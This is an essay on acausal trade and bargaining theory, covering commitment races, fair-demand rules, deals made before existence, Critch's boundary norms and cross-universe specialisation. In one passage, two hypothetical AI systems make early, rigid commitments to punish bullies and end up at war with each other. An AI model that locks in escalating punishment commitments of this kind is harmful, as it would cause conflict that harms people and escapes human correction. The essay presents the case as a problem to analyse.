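Even if Nora could predict Tomas perfectly, she wouldn't know what to do, because what he does may depend on how she responds to her predictions. Treutlein suggests that bargaining theory could describe how agents form beliefs about what others would do, but bargainers face the same circular problem. Suppose a deal would create a gain of 10 units, and Nora and Tomas each demand a share. If their demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what they demanded; otherwise there is no deal.

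| How Nora decides | How Tomas decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts his demand and takes the rest | Demands 9 whatever she does | Nora gets 1, Tomas gets 9 |
| Demands 9 whatever he does | Predicts her demand and takes the rest | Nora gets 9, Tomas gets 1 |
| Predicts his demand and takes the rest | Predicts her demand and takes the rest | Any split is possible |
| Demands 9 whatever he does | Demands 9 whatever she does | No deal |

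If Nora and Tomas each adapt to what they predict the other will do, she might settle for 3 because she expects him to demand 7, while he demands 7 because he expects her to settle for 3. Both predictions are correct, but predictions of a split of 5 and 5, or of 8 and 2, would also be correct if both of them held those predictions. Nora can't find out what Tomas will do and then decide, because his choice isn't determined until she has settled how she would respond to it.

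Proof-based programs like FairBot avoid an endless loop of mutual prediction, but their method doesn't determine the terms of cooperation. One programmer could write a program that cooperates only on an even split, and another could write one that cooperates only if it gets 7 units out of 10.

### The temptation to decide first

The table suggests that Nora should be the one with the fixed demand. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worries that many agents will reason this way. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) concerns agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They make harsh demands if they expect others to give in, and they give in to those that others have already fixed, so each wants to commit first. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

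Nora and Tomas have no shared clock to establish who committed first, so the order in which each learns about the other matters instead. If Nora works out that Tomas has fixed his demand before she has fixed hers, she is in the position of the second driver. She gets there by thinking about him, so she has a reason to commit before she has thought much, even though more thought would lead to a better commitment. Becoming updateless is an extreme case, which Kokotajlo compares to making a whole set of commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at the time.

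He imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they learn about each other and end up at war. The war comes from the promise to punish rather than from the disagreement about what is fair, which is small. When Alice and Bob followed the same two rules, the mismatch left Bob about a thousandth of a unit worse off.

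One objection is that a commitment is useless unless the other side knows about it. A blindfolded driver can't see that her opponent has no steering wheel, so he gains nothing by removing it. Similarly, Nora could refuse to model Tomas so that his commitments can't influence her. But he can still model her and see that she has committed to acting on her first guesses. If both refuse, neither can influence the other, but they can't make a deal based on mutual prediction either.

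*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (Lee, 2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally relied on this kind of refusal. Lee argued that an agent can resist influence by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Four days after posting, he reported a potentially fatal flaw. He now thinks his proposal might still work in a more limited way, by preventing slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

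Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents can avoid the race by making unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose Nora considers 5 units each a fair split, but Tomas demands 6. She agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he expects slightly less than 5 and would have done better to ask for 5. If he demands 9, she agrees with a probability slightly below 5/9. He gains nothing by committing earlier, because her rule is the same whenever he commits. The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreement, because if Tomas believes 6 is his fair share, they still reach a deal about five times in six.

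The rule needs a wider margin if some agents accept any demand. Suppose one agent in ten does, and the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule. An agent who demands 9 units from everyone then expects about 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4 units, more than the 5 he would get by being fair. To deter him, the agents who follow the rule would have to lower their acceptance rate from about 56% to about 51%, and they would lose more deals.

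A deeper objection is that Nora's rule influences Tomas only if he adapts to it. He might have fixed his demand because he expected others to adapt to him. He could also copy her method and punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his, more harshly for larger differences. If Nora adapted to that, she would adopt his idea of fairness. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently intelligent agents won't compete over who can reason one level higher, and that anyone who tries will be refused. His critics accept that agents could behave this way, but see no reason to expect that most will. Nora also loses whenever a refusal leaves both sides with nothing.

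Wei Dai, who introduced UDT, has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and isn't sure that it has a good solution even in theory. He considers it possible that everyone will just try to win the race as cleverly as they can. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about what will happen in practice. Agents that have evolved or learned among others usually have some defence against exploitation, such as a sense of fairness, and anyone who bullies them stands to lose a lot. He also suggests that an agent could put off thinking about what particular opponents might do until it has found a good way to bargain, though it would still have to commit to waiting.

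Similarity gives Nora another reason not to race. If she cuts her thinking short to commit sooner, agents who reason as she does will probably do the same. Suppose Tomas mirrors her demand with probability *m* and otherwise accepts whatever she leaves him. Demanding 9 gives her 9(1 − *m*) on average, while demanding 5 gives her 5 for certain, so she should make the fair demand if *m* is above 4/9. This makes the race less of a danger in ECL than in acausal trade between very different agents who can predict each other well.

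### What distant agents cannot know about Nora

In the part of *Acausal trade* about unusual agents, Armstrong emphasizes how little Tomas could know. Tomas might estimate how often life evolves and run some simulations, but this would give him only a statistical picture of the agents that might exist. If Nora is unusual, she can't tell him that she exists after all and that he should do more for her.

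An agent's own existence is evidence that her type is fairly common, but only for agents of that type. Armstrong concludes that the agent could end up trading mostly with others like herself, who have the least to offer her.

Unusual agents also have less reason to help others. Armstrong imagines a large group of humans who share values and will appoint one person to decide how to use all their resources. By coincidence, the person appointed makes decisions in a way unconnected to how the others make theirs. Distant agents don't know about this accident, so her choice doesn't affect how they treat humanity, and it may be rational for her to keep everything. If her values are unusual too, she has even less to gain from cooperating. The group can't arrange this deliberately, because distant agents could then predict it. Armstrong thinks that if every agent is unusual enough, there may be no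 acausal trade.

In his example, he stipulates that the appointed person's decision is disconnected from everyone else's. Nora rarely has grounds to be sure that hers is. If she excuses herself from helping because she is unusual, she makes the same mistake as the player whose rule is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis".

### Deals as if nobody existed yet

Nora and Tomas might have agreed more easily before they knew who they were. The basic model in Armstrong's *Acausal trade* has agents in separate rooms, each of whom exists only with some probability. He initially ruled out deals the agents would have made before they existed, because he thought such deals could reduce the whole subject to maximizing one universal utility function.

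He later compared several versions of the agreement in the part of *Acausal trade* on decision algorithms. In the first, "waiting souls" represent the possible agents' values and negotiate before the universe begins. They agree that any agent who comes into existence will maximize the sum of everyone's utilities, with each agent's utility weighted by the probability that the agent exists. This sum is the same for every agent, so they share one aim and have nothing left to bargain over.

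In the second version, a utility function counts only if someone who holds it actually exists. Suppose the two possible agents are Nora and Tomas. Under the first agreement, Nora helps Tomas's values until the last unit of help costs her *p*(Tomas exists)/*p*(Nora exists) units. Under the second, she stops when it costs her the probability that Tomas exists, given that she does. If they can't both exist, the second agreement has her give nothing, but the first still has her serve the values of somebody who never lived. (In a third version, agents join only if they expect to gain once they look at who else is likely to be in the network.)

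The difference is large in Armstrong's earlier two-agent example, where an agent that gives *x* units loses *x*²/2. Each agent exists with probability *q*, independently of the other.

| *q* | Agreement before existence: units given, expected result for an existing agent | Agreement that counts only existing agents: units given, expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, +0.5 | 1, +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, +0.125 |
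| 0.1 | 1, −0.4 | 0.1, +0.005 |

The agreement made before existence avoids the double decrease because the amount of help doesn't fall with *q*. When *q* is 0.1, each waiting soul expects a gain of 0.05, because it counts everything done for its values whether or not the agent who would hold them exists. But anyone who already exists, as Nora does, expects to lose by keeping the agreement when *q* is below one half.

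Elsewhere in *Acausal trade*, Armstrong argues that this is like selling insurance after the event. A causal theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem has a selfish reason to become someone who takes one box, as long as the prediction comes after the change. An agent who thinks about Dai's coin toss in advance has a similar reason to become someone who pays the $100. But if she first hears of the bet after the coin has landed heads, she gains nothing by paying. Armstrong gives a version in which the bet depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. The agent is uncertain for a moment, but it makes sense for her to work out the answer rather than make a promise before she knows it.

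With values, Nora never has a moment when she could make a deal and expect to gain from it. Suppose someone tells her that she had an even chance of being born with completely different values, ones she finds stupid. She might have benefited from a deal with that other possible person, but she couldn't have made it before she existed, and it would have been a bad deal for her from the first moment of her life.

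Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that it may be rational to turn yourself into someone who always acts in a certain way, even though some of the resulting acts are irrational. Armstrong's case is more extreme because Nora had no chance to turn herself into such a person.

His argument shows that an agent who lacks this disposition has no selfish reason to acquire it, but not that an agent who already has it is making a mistake. He measures profit from the moment Nora begins to exist. A thoroughly updateless agent would reject that starting point, just as she rejects the moment the coin lands.

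Even so, being updateless doesn't commit her to serving values she might have had. In the coin case, the $10,000 would have gone to someone with the same aims. The UDT formula multiplies the probability of each history by *U*, the agent's own utility. An agent can ignore all her observations when she calculates the probabilities and still use her own *U*. The waiting souls also replace *U* with an average over all possible values. They need a separate argument for that step and a shared view of which agents are possible and how likely each was to exist.

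Armstrong allows some exceptions. Nora might have a reason to agree if she could be a simulation run before the real Nora exists, or if a large network of agents enforced the agreement. She would also have a reason if agents with the other values exist in worlds she cares about. He calls that last case ordinary acausal trade. It is a large exception for ECL, because in a universe so big that nearly every kind of agent exists somewhere, *q* is close to 1 and the two agreements are almost the same. His objection then applies only to the values of agents who exist nowhere.

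Nora must still decide whether to treat her own values as evidence about which values are common. Treutlein's model assumes that agents start from a common prior and then update on their own type. Suppose the prior gives equal chances to 1% and 50% of agents sharing Nora's values, so the expected share is 25.5%. If Nora treats herself as a random draw from all agents, she raises her estimate to about 49%. Tomas, who has different values, reasons the same way and lowers his estimate of that share to about 17%. They now disagree about the numbers, like the paperclip-lovers and staple-lovers. They would agree on the weights if both stuck to the prior, but each would be ignoring relevant evidence. So even if Nora cares only about her own values, she still faces a version of the question raised by the waiting souls.

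### Norms instead of separate bargains

Andrew Critch proposed in 2023 that distant civilizations would settle mainly on general norms, an idea he calls "acausal normalcy". He disagrees with the usual story, in which two civilizations simulate each other and strike a bargain. He thinks simulating a simulation of oneself is wasteful when a short argument would do. He also thinks dealing with one partner at a time is inefficient, because a civilization that produces what many others value can expect all of them to reward it. Besides trading, civilizations can support some norms and refuse deals that violate them, much as countries impose embargoes.

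A norm seems to involve another endless loop, since each civilization wants to know whether the others will follow the norm before following it itself. Critch answers with a result called Payor's lemma, which has a shorter proof than Löb's theorem. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group follows the norm, and let *P* be the statement "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". Suppose the members will all follow the norm if *P* is provable, and that their axioms prove this conditional.

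1. If *x* is true, then *P* is true as well. The axioms prove this, so if *x* is provable, *P* is provable too.
2. If *P* is provable, everyone follows the norm, so *x* is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together show that if *x* is provable, *x* is true. That is *P* itself, so the group now has a proof of *P*.
4. Since *P* is provable, everyone follows the norm.

The proof works for any norm, including a rule that everyone should make paperclips or that the weak should serve the strong. It shows that members who are ready to support a norm on this condition can do so without an endless loop. It doesn't show which norm they will support or how they would learn that distant strangers are ready to do the same.

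Critch's case for particular norms is informal. He suspects that many civilizations would come to respect boundaries, which means getting consent before crossing them. Boundaries here are the separations that let a living thing or a group function, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. He contrasts "get my consent before entering my home" with "copy this season's fashions", and expects most people to find the first norm less shallow. By the same norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and a distant civilization should get it before filling our region with copies of itself.

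He considers moral philosophy a rough attempt to discover such norms, because philosophers ask what reflective beings would endorse. He also thinks the norms would let civilizations survive, since most existing species want to exist and would reject a rule against their existence. But he doesn't claim that anyone follows the norms automatically. People often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey the norms by default.

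His argument about survival supports only a weaker norm than mutual respect. Species that want to survive will oppose a rule that forbids their own existence, but they could still favour one that lets them destroy others. Boundaries between universes are impossible to cross, so the norm between Nora and Tomas has to concern how each treats the beings within their own reach. It therefore closely resembles Oesterheld's advice to the leader of an advanced civilization that discovers a primitive one.

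One critic of Critch's argument finds it plausible, but far from clear, that boundaries matter. Human moral philosophy reflects human biology and circumstances, while norms among distant civilizations may depend on facts that nobody on Earth knows. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we can't guess, and we might be breaking their norm without realizing it.

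Another critic thinks people on Earth respect boundaries because those who cross them risk getting hurt. If so, the norm would do little to protect anyone too weak to retaliate, except while stronger civilizations remain unsure of their own rank.

Some critics also doubt that any simple generalization could cover all possible civilizations. If they are right, Nora would need accurate simulations after all. Critch's supporters reply that we can predict a lot about people from general ideas like "government" and "economy" without simulating each person. We can do this because we have observed many governments and economies. Nobody has observed a second civilization, so Nora would have to rely on theory to find patterns that hold across all of them.

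### A market that nobody can see

Civilizations might learn from norms what to avoid, but not what to produce. In 2026, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that if acausal cooperation works, each universe should produce whatever it can make most efficiently relative to the others, regardless of what its own inhabitants want. He expects the gains from specializing to be enormous because different universes may have very different physical laws. People who love "widgets" might fill their universe with "diamonds" because diamond-lovers elsewhere live in a universe much better at producing widgets.

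Agents needn't trade in pairs. Nora could make diamonds, in effect earning credit with diamond-lovers everywhere, and use that credit to get widgets made wherever they take the fewest resources. She couldn't get much in return for easy favours, though. Even if a distant agent badly wanted a particular pattern built, many others could build it too, and competition would reduce her return until it only covered the resources she used. Stein-Perlman also suggests that universes with no special advantage might go to people with unusual wishes, such as wanting an entire universe, however small, used in one particular way.

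The market picture and a shared utility function can lead to different actions. Suppose Nora wants widgets and her universe can make either 3 diamonds or 1 widget. Tomas wants diamonds and his universe can make either 10 diamonds or 4 widgets. Tomas can make more of either, but he gives up only 2.5 diamonds per widget, while Nora gives up 3. If Nora makes 3 diamonds and Tomas makes between 1 and 1.2 widgets, both do better than if each made only what they wanted. With 1.1 widgets, Nora gets 1.1 instead of 1, and Tomas gets 10.25 diamonds instead of 10. But if both maximize the total number of diamonds and widgets, counted equally, they make 13 diamonds and Nora gets no widgets.

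Stein-Perlman acknowledges this weakness in the market analogy. He thinks agents may adopt a compromise utility function instead of trading, in which case comparative advantage may not matter. The right weights would help, but they would not always settle what each agent should make. If a widget counts for exactly 2.5 diamonds, Tomas is indifferent between making widgets and making diamonds, so he and Nora would still have to agree separately on how he divides his resources.

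Some readers doubted that other universes exist, or that goods made there could benefit anyone here. Stein-Perlman declined to defend in detail either the existence of other universes or the feasibility of acausal cooperation. He presented his conclusion as conditional on both.

Another reader argued that societies that sacrifice their own interests for distant strangers would do worse than others and so become rare. That would be a serious problem for a society still competing with its neighbours, but it matters less if a civilization starts to specialize only once its position is secure, which is possible in Stein-Perlman's story.

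The absence of prices is a harder problem. In an ordinary market, a baker uses less flour when its price rises, and she doesn't need to know why it rose. Nobody can post a price between universes. Nora would have to calculate what a diamond is worth from her own estimates of what every universe can make and what everyone in them wants, and Tomas would have to reach roughly the same figure from his.
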